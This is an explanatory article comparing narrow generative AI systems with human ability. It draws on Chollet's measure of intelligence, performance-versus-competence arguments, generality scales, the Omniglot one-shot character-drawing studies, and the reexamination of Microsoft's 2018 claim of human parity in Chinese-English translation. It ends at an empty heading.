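# How single-purpose generative AI compares with the breadth of human ability

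## What is compared, and how the comparison can mislead

A single-purpose generative system is a model trained to produce one kind of output for one kind of task, such as translating news articles, choosing chess moves, drawing handwritten letters or writing stories for small children. Several of these systems match or beat people on a test of their one task. Each task is a narrow skill, a small and well-bounded part of what people can do. Someone who plays chess also cooks, argues, ties knots and reads faces, and learns new skills when needed. A chess program that beats this person has matched one skill out of thousands. What we can conclude from the win about machine and human ability depends on what the test covered and how the program became good at chess.

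A general-purpose model is a single model, trained on very varied data, that people use for many unrelated tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are familiar examples. Scope is the range of tasks and conditions over which a system or a person performs well, and these models have a much wider scope than a chess program.

### How a generative model works

A generative model is a program that produces new items resembling a collection of examples. Nearly all current ones are neural networks. A neural network takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them many times, and outputs other numbers. The adjustable numbers inside the network are its parameters, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.

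Text shows the training procedure most simply. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words and serve as the unit for counting text data. The parameters start at random values, and then a training program repeats the same few steps:

1. The network receives a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next.
2. The training program looks up the token that actually came next and computes a penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to it. A probability of 0.10 costs 2.30, and a probability of 0.20 costs 1.61.
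3. For each parameter, the program works out whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would lower the penalty, and shifts the parameter a little that way.
4. The program moves on to other stretches of text, often many millions of them.

The parameters usually stay fixed after training. To generate text, software runs the network on an opening, picks the next token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A translation model works the same way, with the source sentence as an extra input. A chess network can take a board position and return a probability for each move. Many image generators learn to remove noise that the training program has added to pictures, then make a new picture by applying the same process to pure noise.

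The penalty measures success only on the training examples. It takes separate tests to find out what the network does with anything unlike them.

An AI system with a single type of output can still have many purposes. A language model outputs only tokens, but people can write translations, computer code and chess moves as tokens, so the model has many uses. A broad model can also be built into a product with only one use. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) treats a system that writes personalized bedtime stories and a system that plays the board game Go as nearly useless for other tasks. That is fair for the Go system, but the story writer was in all likelihood a general-purpose language model prompted to write bedtime stories.

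*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes a more practical sign of narrowness: after a small change in context or task, people typically have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it works as well as it did.

### Three meanings of "as good as a human"

"Human-level" can mean that a system scores the same as a person on a specific test of a specific task. Most headlines about human-level AI report this kind of functional match.

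It can also mean being able to do as wide a range of tasks as a person can. No chess program comes close to this standard, however well it plays.

The claim that an AI system matches human breadth can also mean that it learns new tasks from about as much practice as a person needs. This is a claim about data efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of training data. If one system learns chess from a thousand games and another reaches the same level after ten million, a test of playing strength will not show the difference.

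For Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, learning of this kind is what intelligence consists in. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, and the definition has four ingredients. Scope is the set of tasks over which one measures. Priors are whatever relevant knowledge the system has before training begins, whether evolution or an engineer put it there. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. Generalization difficulty is the extent to which the test demands something that success in training did not require. Slightly simplified in notation, the formula is:

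$$I=\underset{T\,\in\,\text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is how much the person measuring values solving it. The sum runs over the courses of training $C$ that bring the system to that level, each weighted by its probability $p_C$. The fraction divides generalization difficulty $GD$ by priors $P$ plus experience $E$. Suppose two systems with priors of 0.2 reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. If one needed experience of 0.3 and the other 0.8, their fractions are 1 and 0.5, so the faster learner counts as twice as intelligent on that task.

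Chollet measures $GD$, $P$ and $E$ by the length of computer programs. Priors ($P$) are the share of the shortest program that solves the task well enough which the system's starting state already supplies. Generalization difficulty ($GD$) is the share still missing when one has both the starting state and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. If that training program already passes the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score. No general procedure finds shortest programs, so nobody can compute the score for a real chess network or a child, and the formula is more useful as a list of things to ask about.

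Chollet's measure penalizes skill that developers have "bought" with built-in knowledge or data. He imagines a program that stores past situations with the right responses and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. Given unlimited recorded play, this lookup table could reach any level of skill at a video game without generalizing any better. His real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. But it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

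Chollet distinguishes degrees of generalization, and what a test result shows depends on which degree the test measures. Local generalization means handling new examples of a familiar kind, such as new photographs of cats and dogs after training on many others. Broad generalization means handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. Chollet's example is a robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones. A test made from held-back examples of the training data measures only local generalization. Measuring the other kinds requires an out-of-distribution test, which presents situations of a kind that did not occur in training. In 2019 Chollet judged that the deep networks of the time managed only local generalization, but he left open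 that later methods might do better.

A comparison also has to specify what on the machine's side is being compared with the person. Chollet separates the process that acquires a skill from the "skill program" it produces. A finished chess network with fixed parameters is a skill program. The learning happened earlier, in the training procedure and in the minds of the engineers who designed it. A human player combines the two and keeps learning during the match. General-purpose models blur the distinction because they can learn a task from a few examples in their input while their parameters stay fixed.

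Chollet argues that asking which of two learners needed less experience makes sense only if they are compared on the same tasks, at a level of skill both can reach, and with similar prior knowledge. He bases his measure on tasks that matter to people, partly because he regards human intelligence as itself specialized, which is disputed. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical reply to his definition written as a dialogue, one speaker grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. The distinction between having a skill and acquiring one is usable without settling that argument.

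### Performance and competence

Performance is the score on a particular test under particular conditions. Competence is the underlying ability that the score is supposed to measure, including what that ability would allow in other situations. Only performance can be observed directly, and most mistakes in comparing people with machines occur when we infer competence from performance.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, warned that when people hear a machine has performed some task, they mistakenly credit it with the general competence of a person who can perform that task. His example was a photograph of people playing Frisbee. Someone who can caption it correctly can presumably also say what shape a Frisbee is and roughly how far one flies. A captioning program of that time could write the caption but answer neither question.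 General-purpose models now answer both easily, but the example still applies to a system that only produces captions.

Among people, inferring wider ability from one skill usually works. Chollet's explanation is that nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have acquired the skill through a general ability to learn, which would have served for many other skills. People who score well on one mental test also tend to score well on others. A chess program can get its strength from its programmers' knowledge or from an enormous number of games, and neither source implies any wider ability. Chollet writes that when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers had learned how to build a chess machine but little, if anything, about human thought.

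In a later post, *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks restated his warning as a law: people who see an AI system perform a task immediately estimate its competence in related areas, and usually estimate far too high. Observers can evidently underestimate AI systems too, since Brooks also wrote in that post that large language models cannot reason at all, a judgment that later models have made outdated.

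*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) mainly addresses that other direction. Firestone, a psychologist, borrows his method from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object floating unsupported than at one resting on a surface. They know that things fall, but their clumsy hands keep them from showing it. A machine's odd failure may likewise come from the conditions of the test. Firestone proposes three rules for what he calls "species-fair" comparisons.

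One rule is to place human limits on the machine. Adversarial examples are pictures with tiny alterations that people don't notice but that change an image classifier's answer. The machine receives the exact digital file, while a person sees it through a screen and an eye, so these examples don't prove that machines and people process images in utterly different ways, as they once seemed to. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and searched for alterations that still fooled them. An alteration that made the networks mistake a cat for a dog had to add features that also looked doglike to people, and people who saw the picture briefly called it a dog.

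The reverse rule is to give people the same limits as the machine. Some classifiers confidently label meaningless patterns as "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", which no person would do unprompted. But the classifier must choose from a fixed list of labels and cannot answer "some gray bars on a swirl". When Zhou and Firestone had people label the same patterns from such a list, their choices matched the machine's more often than chance would predict.

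Firestone's remaining rule is to fit the task to people and machines separately, even if that means using different materials for each. Ullman and colleagues had found that people can recognize an object from a small patch of a photograph, but that their accuracy collapses once the patch shrinks past a critical size. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, and the team concluded that human recognition, unlike machine recognition, rests on discrete features. But the patches came from experiments with people. When Funke and colleagues used the network to determine the patches instead, its accuracy collapsed in the same way.

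These accommodations do not remove every gap. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Neither eyesight nor a restricted list of answers could explain this gap, so Firestone accepts it as a real difference in competence for networks of that design.

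These comparisons between people and networks all concern image recognition and date from 2016 to 2020, but their reasoning readily applies to generative systems. The result of a chess match depends partly on how much time each side has to think, and the result of a drawing test depends partly on whether people use a pen or a mouse. Firestone also warns against comparing a machine under poor conditions with an imagined person at their best, so the choice of human opponents is also one of the test's conditions.

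### Grading how general a system is

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) places AI systems on a grid of performance and generality. Performance is how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The grid's examples are approximate placements from 2023, and general-purpose models have improved greatly since then.

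| Level in Morris and colleagues | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa; language models on short essays and simple coding | None in 2023 |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None in 2023 |
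| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue; the Go program AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold (protein structures); AlphaZero and Stockfish (chess) | None in 2023 |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so an AI writing system is compared with people who are literate and fluent in the language. The choice of comparison group can change a rating considerably. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But most people cannot draw well, so outperforming them is a much lower bar than reaching the 90th percentile of people who can. The team also notes that DALL-E 2 drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and that it might rank only as Competent in practice because most users found it hard to write prompts that produced its best results.

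The grid defines range less precisely than score. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks make up generality and what share of them a system must pass. A follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), still finds that existing tests miss part of the breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

Two columns are also very few. A program that plays one board game and a car that drives itself through a city are both narrow in this grid. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, and they propose five, above a zero level for systems that can do nothing in any domain:

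- G.1: mastery of one specific task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to closely related domains
- G.2: mastery of a closely related set of tasks with a common structure, such as board games
- G.3: success in several domains that call on different cognitive abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones
- G.4: success in the majority of human cognitive domains
- G.5: the entire suite of human cognitive tasks

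Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo at G.1, a Waymo self-driving car at G.2 and ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3. Their scale separates the Go program from the car and makes transfer to neighboring tasks part of the grade. But it doesn't define "mastery" by a standard such as a percentile of human performance, so it works best together with a scale that uses percentiles. "Better than 99 percent of skilled players, at one game, with no transfer to another" is a far more informative description of a system than "human-level".

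Four questions cover most of what is needed to describe how a single-purpose system compares with people. Did the system match a whole skill, or only a part that was easy to score? What test was used, which people was the system compared with, and whose constraints applied? How much data was the system trained on, and how many parameters does it have, given that more data can raise a score? When someone widened the task with new material, changed rules or a neighboring job, what could the system still do, and where did it fail?

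## Drawing a new handwritten character from one example

Someone who sees an unfamiliar letter once can usually recognize it in another person's handwriting, guess how the pen moved, and write the letter themselves. They can also make up a new letter that looks as if it belongs to the same alphabet. Even this tiny part of what people can do involves several abilities, and a system can match people at one while lacking the rest.

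Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, compared people and machines on these abilities. To do this, they collected Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. Some alphabets are in everyday use, such as Greek and Korean, and others come from television shows or video games. Online workers copied the printed characters with a mouse, trackpad or tablet. The dataset holds 20 drawings of each character, each stored as both an image and a recording of the pen's path.

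A system may train on 30 of the alphabets, which contain 964 characters. The test characters come from the other 20 alphabets, and the system gets a single image of each. "Learning from one example" therefore means seeing one example of the new character after training on many other characters.

### Characters as small drawing programs

The model that Lake and colleagues built, Bayesian program learning (BPL), represents a character as a short program for moving a pen. A program consists of strokes, which run from pen down to pen up. Each stroke consists of sub-strokes, with a brief pause of the pen between them. Lake and colleagues extracted about 55,000 sub-strokes from the training drawings and grouped similar ones into a library of 1,250 basic pen movements. To make up a character, BPL goes through three steps:

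1. It picks a number of strokes, and a number of sub-strokes for each stroke, at the frequencies found in the training drawings.
2. It fills each stroke with movements from the library. Each choice depends on the previous one, so common sequences such as right angles come up often.
3. It decides where each stroke begins. Half of the strokes begin somewhere along an earlier stroke, 11 percent at the end of one and 5 percent at the start of one. The other 34 percent get a position of their own.

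The finished program can produce any number of drawings. On each run, BPL slightly varies the shape, size and position of the strokes, as a human hand would, and then computes where the ink falls. For $M$ drawings of one character, the probability of the whole process is

$$P(\psi)\prod_{m=1}^{M}P(\theta^{(m)}\mid\psi)\,P(I^{(m)}\mid\theta^{(m)})$$

Here $\psi$ is the program, $\theta^{(m)}$ is the set of pen movements on one run, and $I^{(m)}$ is the resulting image. The first factor is high for programs that resemble those of the training characters. The second is low when the pen movements stray far from the program, and the third is low when the ink does not match the image.

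In the tests, BPL has to work backwards from an image to a program. There are far too many possible programs to try them all, so the search takes shortcuts:

1. BPL thins the lines in the image to a width of one pixel and marks every end point and fork.
2. It traces the lines many times with an imaginary pen, making partly random choices at the forks. The pen prefers to go straight on. Lifting it counts as much as a turn of 45 degrees, and going back over a line counts as much as a turn of 90. The search moves on after 150 complete tracings or 100 distinct strokes.
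3. It cuts the strokes into sub-strokes, matches these with the library, and keeps the most probable candidates.
4. It adjusts the curves of each candidate, and the order and direction of its strokes, to fit the original image as well as possible.

To draw a new version of the character, BPL picks one of its ten best programs and runs it with new variation. The chance of picking a program is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so BPL picks the best one about 34 percent of the time and the tenth about 3 percent. To recognize the character in another image, BPL adjusts its best five programs to that image and computes how probable the match is.

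### The tests against people

In the recognition test, a participant saw one image of a new character and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, drawn by someone else. Forty people did ten trials each, one per alphabet, and got 4.5 percent wrong. BPL got 3.3 percent wrong, a network optimized for this task 8.0 percent, and a standard image-recognition network 13.5 percent. BPL's lead over people may not mean much. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) points out that the participants answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy, so 4.5 percent is an upper limit on the human error rate.

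For the drawing test, 18 people drew new examples of characters they had seen once, which gave nine human drawings per character. BPL made nine drawings from the same image. Judges saw the two sets side by side and had to say which one came from the computer. They were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and only 3 of the 48 judges did reliably better than chance over 49 trials.

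This is a functional match under fairly specific conditions. Lake and colleagues redrew all strokes with the same kind of line and matched the sizes of the characters by hand, so that the judges could not rely on differences in line or size. People drew with a mouse or trackpad, which probably made their drawings rougher than pen and paper would have. The judges were ordinary online workers, and Lake and colleagues acknowledge that artists or copyists might notice more.

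Recognizing and redrawing a character are two of the five Omniglot tasks. In the other three, judges again tried to pick out the machine.

| Task | Test | Result for BPL |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize a new character | Find it among 20 characters of the same alphabet | 3.3% errors (people: 4.5%) |
| Draw new examples of it | Judges compare two sets of nine drawings | Judges right 52% of the time |
| Work out its strokes | Judges compare films of a person and BPL drawing it | Judges right 59% of the time |
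| Make up characters for a given alphabet | Judges compare two sets of four new characters | Judges right 49% of the time |
| Make up characters freely | Judges compare sets of new characters, with no alphabet to match | Judges right 51% of the time |

BPL did worst on the order and direction of strokes, where 6 of 30 judges could reliably tell its work from a person's. For the two tasks with made-up characters, Lake and colleagues extended the model so that it tends to reuse whole strokes from earlier characters. They also limited the human participants to three seconds per character, because a very elaborate design would have shown that a person drew it.

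The 49 percent for matching an alphabet is poor evidence that BPL's characters fit the alphabet's style. In a control condition, Lake and colleagues assigned the characters to the wrong alphabets, and the judges were still right only 49 percent of the time. The test does show that BPL makes up plausible characters, and Lake and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which the model captured style about as well as people did.

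They also tested versions of BPL with parts removed, and found that a model can do well on some of the five tasks and poorly on others. One version had no learned preferences about how strokes are shaped and connected. It recognized characters almost as well as the full model, with 3.5 percent errors, and judges identified its redrawn characters as machine-made only 54 percent of the time. But when it made up new characters for an alphabet, judges identified them 69 percent of the time, a weakness that the recognition score alone would not have shown.

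Even the full model doesn't explicitly represent some features that people notice in characters, such as parallel lines, symmetry, and optional parts like the crossbar that some people put on a 7. None of the five tasks involves using characters to communicate, which is what people mainly use them for.

### What BPL and people already had

BPL trained on about 19,000 drawings, 20 for each of 964 characters, and the training data included the recorded pen movements as well as the images. Lake and colleagues also built in the knowledge that characters consist of strokes, that a stroke can start on another stroke, and how a moving pen leaves ink. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, these are priors, and they make the task easier.

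People also bring prior knowledge to the task. Most adults can read and write only one or a few alphabets, but they have years of practice at drawing, know from experience what a pen does, and have looked at shapes all their lives. Nobody has counted this experience, so it can't be compared directly with the 19,000 drawings.

Lake and colleagues also retrained BPL on two sets of only five alphabets each, to bring its training closer to a person's experience. One set was Latin, Greek, Korean, Early Aramaic and Balinese. BPL's recognition errors were 4.3 and 4.0 percent, hardly more than with 30 alphabets, while the standard network's rose from 13.5 percent to 24.0 and 22.3 percent. In the drawing test, judges identified the retrained versions of BPL 52 and 57 percent of the time. BPL's built-in structure evidently makes up for a lot of training data. These tests don't show whether people also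 start with such structure or acquire it by scribbling and watching others write.

### The complaint of 2019

Many researchers adopted Omniglot after 2015, but mainly to test recognition. In their 2019 progress report, Lake and colleagues complained that they had asked for a single model that performs all five tasks at a human level, but no new algorithm had even attempted all five.

Many of the recognition results also came from an easier test, in which the candidate characters came from different alphabets and so looked less alike. The networks trained on 40 alphabets, and the researchers quadrupled the number of training characters to 4,800 by treating rotated copies as new characters. Lake and colleagues tried one of the best of these systems, a prototypical network, on the original test. A prototypical network learns to turn images into lists of numbers, with similar lists for drawings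 of the same character, and then matches a new image to the example with the closest list. Its error rate was 4.0 percent on the easier test, 13.7 percent on the original one, and about 30 percent after training on only five alphabets.

Networks soon caught up on recognition. Polis and Ilin (2021), in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, trained a network to compare two images part by part. On the original test, without rotated copies, it reached 97.5 percent accuracy, higher than both BPL and people. It reached 100 percent when it could assume that the 20 images to be recognized all showed different characters, and so use each answer only once. The human participants could not do this because each saw only one trial per alphabet. With five training alphabets, the network's accuracy fell to 79 percent, but adding rotated copies raised it to 95.1 percent, close to BPL's 95.8.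 The network can recognize characters but cannot draw them.

Progress on the wider goal was slower. *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (Feinman and Lake, 2020) lists nine models that came after BPL, none of which attempted more than three of the five tasks. The paper's own model covers all but one, making up characters for a given alphabet. Like BPL, it divides characters into strokes and uses built-in rules to turn pen movements into ink, but it uses neural networks to learn what strokes look like and how they fit together. This removes some of BPL's assumptions, such as the four fixed ways to place a stroke. The model still needs recorded pen movements for training.

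### Recognizable and varied drawings

A judge's guess about which drawings came from a machine does not measure how varied the drawings are. Boutin, Singhal and colleagues (2022), in *Diversity vs. Recognizability*, therefore give each generator two scores. Recognizability is the share of its drawings that a separate network assigns to the right character after seeing one example of each of 20 characters. Diversity is how much the drawings of one character differ from each other:

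$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(v_i)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}f(v_k)\right)^2}$$

In this formula, $v_1,\dots,v_N$ are the drawings, and $f$ is a second network that turns each drawing into a list of features. Comparing features instead of pixels makes the score less sensitive to trivial changes, such as moving the drawing slightly to one side. A generator that copies its example exactly gets perfect recognizability and no diversity, while one that scribbles at random gets the reverse. The human scores come from the Omniglot drawings, and the generator whose two scores are closest to the human scores is the most humanlike.

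Boutin and colleagues compared two families of generators, using models with about 6 to 7 million parameters each. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn to make drawings that a second network, trained to detect generated drawings, classifies as real. The GANs' drawings were easy to recognize but too much alike. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) learn to compress drawings into a few numbers and reconstruct them, then make new drawings from new numbers. The VAEs' drawings were more varied but harder to recognize. A likely reason is that a GAN can succeed by producing only the most typical drawings, whereas a VAE has to account for every training drawing and also produces some that resemble none of them.

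The best match to people was a VAE called the Neural Statistician, which learns from several drawings of the same character at a time. When Boutin and colleagues raised the number of drawings from 2 to 20, recognizability rose from 53 to 96 percent and diversity fell by half. The number of parameters stayed the same, so the improvement did not come from a larger model.

These results do not carry over directly to the 2015 test. Boutin and colleagues held back three characters from each alphabet for testing, so the generators had already trained on the rest of each alphabet. The human drawings are also less varied than they could be, because the Omniglot participants were told to copy accurately.

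Boutin, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models as Artists*, used more varied drawings from Quick, Draw!, a game in which people have less than 20 seconds to draw a named object. They sorted the drawings into 665 visual concepts with 500 variations each, treating clocks with hands and digital clocks, for example, as different concepts. They trained generators with about 12 to 13 million parameters on 550 of the concepts, or 275,000 drawings. On both these drawings and Omniglot, diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, came closer to the human scores than GANs and VAEs of the same size.

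A gap remained between people and models on unusual drawings. Boutin and colleagues measured originality as the distance between a drawing and the example it was based on. At an originality of 0.75, recognizability was 96 percent for human drawings, about 92 percent for the best diffusion model and 87 percent for a simpler one. The team also asked 102 people to mark the parts of a drawing that matter for recognizing it, and compared them with the parts that most influenced the model. People marked a few small features, such as a cat's ears, while the whole outline of the head influenced the model. Boutin and colleagues suggest that people can vary a drawing freely because they know which few parts have to stay.

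But the people in this comparison had a different task from the machine. A Quick, Draw! player reads the word "cat" and sketches one after a lifetime of seeing cats. The generator gets one drawing of a kind of object that was not in its training data. Some of the human advantage at high originality may therefore come from knowing the object, rather than from being better at learning from one example.

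Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues (*Latent Representation Matters*, 2024) narrowed the gap further and called it "almost closed". Their diffusion models work on a compressed description of each drawing, a list of 128 numbers, and they tried six ways of organizing these descriptions. The best single method places each drawing close to the typical example of its concept. On the plot of originality against recognizability, it brought the model to within 0.04 of the human point, compared with 0.15 for a method that only separates the training concepts from each other.

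This result calls for caution because the winning method uses the same training objective as the prototypical network that scores recognizability, so the generator may have learned to make drawings that this particular network scores highly. Boutin and colleagues answer concerns about the scoring networks by noting that the same ones score human and machine drawings, but this would not remove such an advantage. The winning method also agreed best with the parts of the drawings that people had marked as important, which is better evidence because the prototypical network played no role in that comparison. A test with human judges, like the one in 2015, would settle the matter more directly.

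### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still represent characters as drawing programs. *Towards a universal language of concepts*, a 2026 survey, presents BPL as an example of learning a visual concept from one instance. *Bridging Vision, Language, and Mathematics* (2025) describes a model that converts the image of a character into a program of smooth curves. The model was trained only on modern Chinese characters but could also reconstruct characters in Oracle Bone Script, an ancient form of Chinese writing, which is an out-of-distribution test. It did much better at reconstruction than GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. Reconstructing a character is close to the Omniglot task of working out its strokes, but the other four Omniglot tasks would need separate tests.

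General-purpose models can now draw too. In *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) had 14 of them turn a fragment, such as a few connected lines, into the most original drawing they could. The models drew lines and shapes by calling software tools and looked at the canvas after every turn. Twelve people rated each drawing without knowing which ones came from machines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' drawings averaged 0.56 for creativity, against 0.41 for 300 human drawings, and GPT-6 Astra's were the most creative. The human drawings were more recognizable, averaging 0.53 against the models' 0.45, and only 4 of the 14 models beat the human average. The models revised their drawings little, and each kept returning to a small set of ideas.

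Completing a fragment is a different skill from redrawing an unfamiliar letter, so we cannot infer from these ratings how the same models would do on Omniglot. A model that accepts images and can draw with tools could attempt all five Omniglot tasks, but none of these studies included such a test. The results would need careful interpretation, because a general-purpose model's training data may well include the test alphabets, and perhaps the Omniglot drawings too, in which case the characters would not be new to it.

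## Machine translation and the claim of human parity

In March 2018, a team at Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Within months, two research groups reexamined the same translations, and in both studies professional translators preferred the human version. These studies differed from Microsoft's evaluation in the texts they used, the judges, and how much of each article the judges could see.

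### The system and its test

The best version of the system described in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) combined nine neural networks. Each network proposed up to eight translations of a sentence, and a separate program picked one, based partly on how much it resembled English news text and how well another network could reconstruct the Chinese original from it. Judging by the sizes of their layers, the networks had roughly 250 to 400 million parameters each.

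The main training data consisted of 18 million pairs of Chinese and English sentences, largely from United Nations documents. The team added about 7 million sentences that existed in only one of the two languages and had the networks translate them. Three of the nine networks received another 35 or 50 million pairs. A person who studied 18 million pairs for ten seconds each, eight hours a day, would need 17 years. With all this data, the networks were trained for one direction of translation and one kind of text, and Hassan and colleagues did not claim the result would hold for other directions or kinds of text.

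For comparison, Microsoft ordered human translations from a vendor, with instructions to translate from scratch. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence with one English translation and rated how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning, on a slider from 0 to 100. The sentences came in random order, so the judges could not follow an article. The researchers mixed in deliberately damaged translations to identify careless judges.

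The system averaged 69.0 points and the vendor's translators 68.5. An older set of human translations scored 62.1, and Google Translate 54.1. In a sample of 500 sentences translated by the system, the team found wrong words in 7.6 percent and missing words in 5.5 percent.

Human judges were necessary because automatic scores of the time could be badly misleading. The standard one, BLEU, counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. One of Microsoft's references was Google Translate output that people had corrected. Against that reference, Google Translate scored 47 and Microsoft's best system scored 30, although the human judges ranked Google last.

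### Parity as a statistical criterion

Hassan and colleagues defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations. A difference is significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large, conventionally less than 5 percent of the time. A system can therefore meet this definition even when a real gap exists, because the test may be too small to detect it, and smaller tests can miss larger gaps.

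The team standardized each judge's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With $n$ independent scores for each of two sets of translations, the smallest difference that counts as significant is roughly

$$d_{\min}\approx 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With 600 scores each, this is 0.11. With 2,400, it is 0.06.

Microsoft based its main result on at least 1,827 scores per system, but these came from three rounds with the same sentences and nearly the same judges. The team also tested three new samples of sentences, with just over 600 scores per system in each. The human translations scored higher than the system's by about 0.04, 0.10 and 0.08. None of the gaps was significant, so each sample counted as another case of parity. But the human translations scored higher in all three samples, and the average gap of 0.07 is close to the smallest difference that one sample of the combined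 size could detect.

To show that two translators are equally good, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a gap still counts as equal, then show that the real gap is smaller.

### Single sentences and whole documents

An invented example shows what a judge of single sentences can miss. Suppose that a Chinese news report uses one word for a clinic throughout and leaves out the subject of its last sentence, as Chinese grammar allows. A system that translates each sentence separately might produce this:

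1. "Ms. Lin, who runs the community hospital on Willow Street, will close it on Friday."
2. "Half the nurses have left the neighborhood clinic since May."
3. "He hopes to reopen the health center in spring."

Each sentence is an acceptable translation on its own, because the Chinese word can mean any of the three institutions and nothing in the last sentence shows who is hoping. But a reader of the whole report will think it is about three institutions and wonder who "he" is. A human translator who writes "the hospital" and "she" gets credit only if the judge sees the sentences together.

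Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) therefore had professional translators compare its output with the vendor's translations, both in single sentences and in whole articles. Four translators saw the Chinese source and chose the version that conveyed its meaning better. Four others saw only the two translations and chose the better English. Both groups could declare a tie. The table shows the number of judgments for each outcome.

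| Question | Unit | Human better | Tie | Machine better | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Single sentences | 86 | 19 | 103 | No |
| Meaning | Whole articles | 104 | 22 | 74 | Yes |
| English | Single sentences | 106 | 36 | 66 | Yes |
| English | Whole articles | 99 | 57 | 44 | Yes |

Excluding ties, the human translation won 46 percent of the sentence comparisons on meaning and 58 percent of the article comparisons. In one article about an app, the human translator wrote the app's name as "WeChat Move the Car" every time. The machine system translated it as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" within six sentences.

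The translators preferred the human English even in single sentences, so missing context does not fully explain their preference. Microsoft's judges had rated only accuracy of meaning, so their scores could easily fail to reflect the machine's weaker English. The translators agreed with each other only a little more than chance would predict, which is common when both translations are good.

### The choice of texts and judges

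Another problem was the test set, which came from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual event where many systems translate the same new texts. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) point out in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that about half of the set's 2,001 Chinese sentences were themselves translations from English, so the system only had to translate them back into their original language. Translators tend to simplify, and these sentences did have a less varied vocabulary than those originally written in Chinese.

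Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank the vendor's, Microsoft's and Google's translations of each sentence. The judges went through the articles in order and saw the sentences before and after the one they were ranking. TrueSkill, a rating method, then converted the rankings into scores.

| Judgments included | Human | Microsoft | Significant? |
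|---|---|---|---|
| All texts, all judges | 1.59 | 1.23 | Yes |
| Texts originally in English | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
| Texts originally in Chinese | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Originally Chinese, professional translators only | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Originally Chinese, researchers only | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |

The researchers' judgments alone could still have supported a claim of parity, but the professionals saw a much larger gap and agreed with each other more. Toral and colleagues then reanalyzed Microsoft's data using only the sentences originally written in Chinese. On these sentences, the crowd workers' scores also showed a significant advantage for the human translations.

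This study covers only one language pair and five judges. All the judges saw the neighboring sentences, so the study cannot isolate the effect of context as Läubli and colleagues did.

The human translations were not very good either. Toral and colleagues found missing words and errors such as "take a look of", and suspected that the translator was inexperienced or had hastily corrected a machine translation. Human parity always means parity with particular translators working for a particular fee and deadline.

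### The WMT evaluations up to 2026

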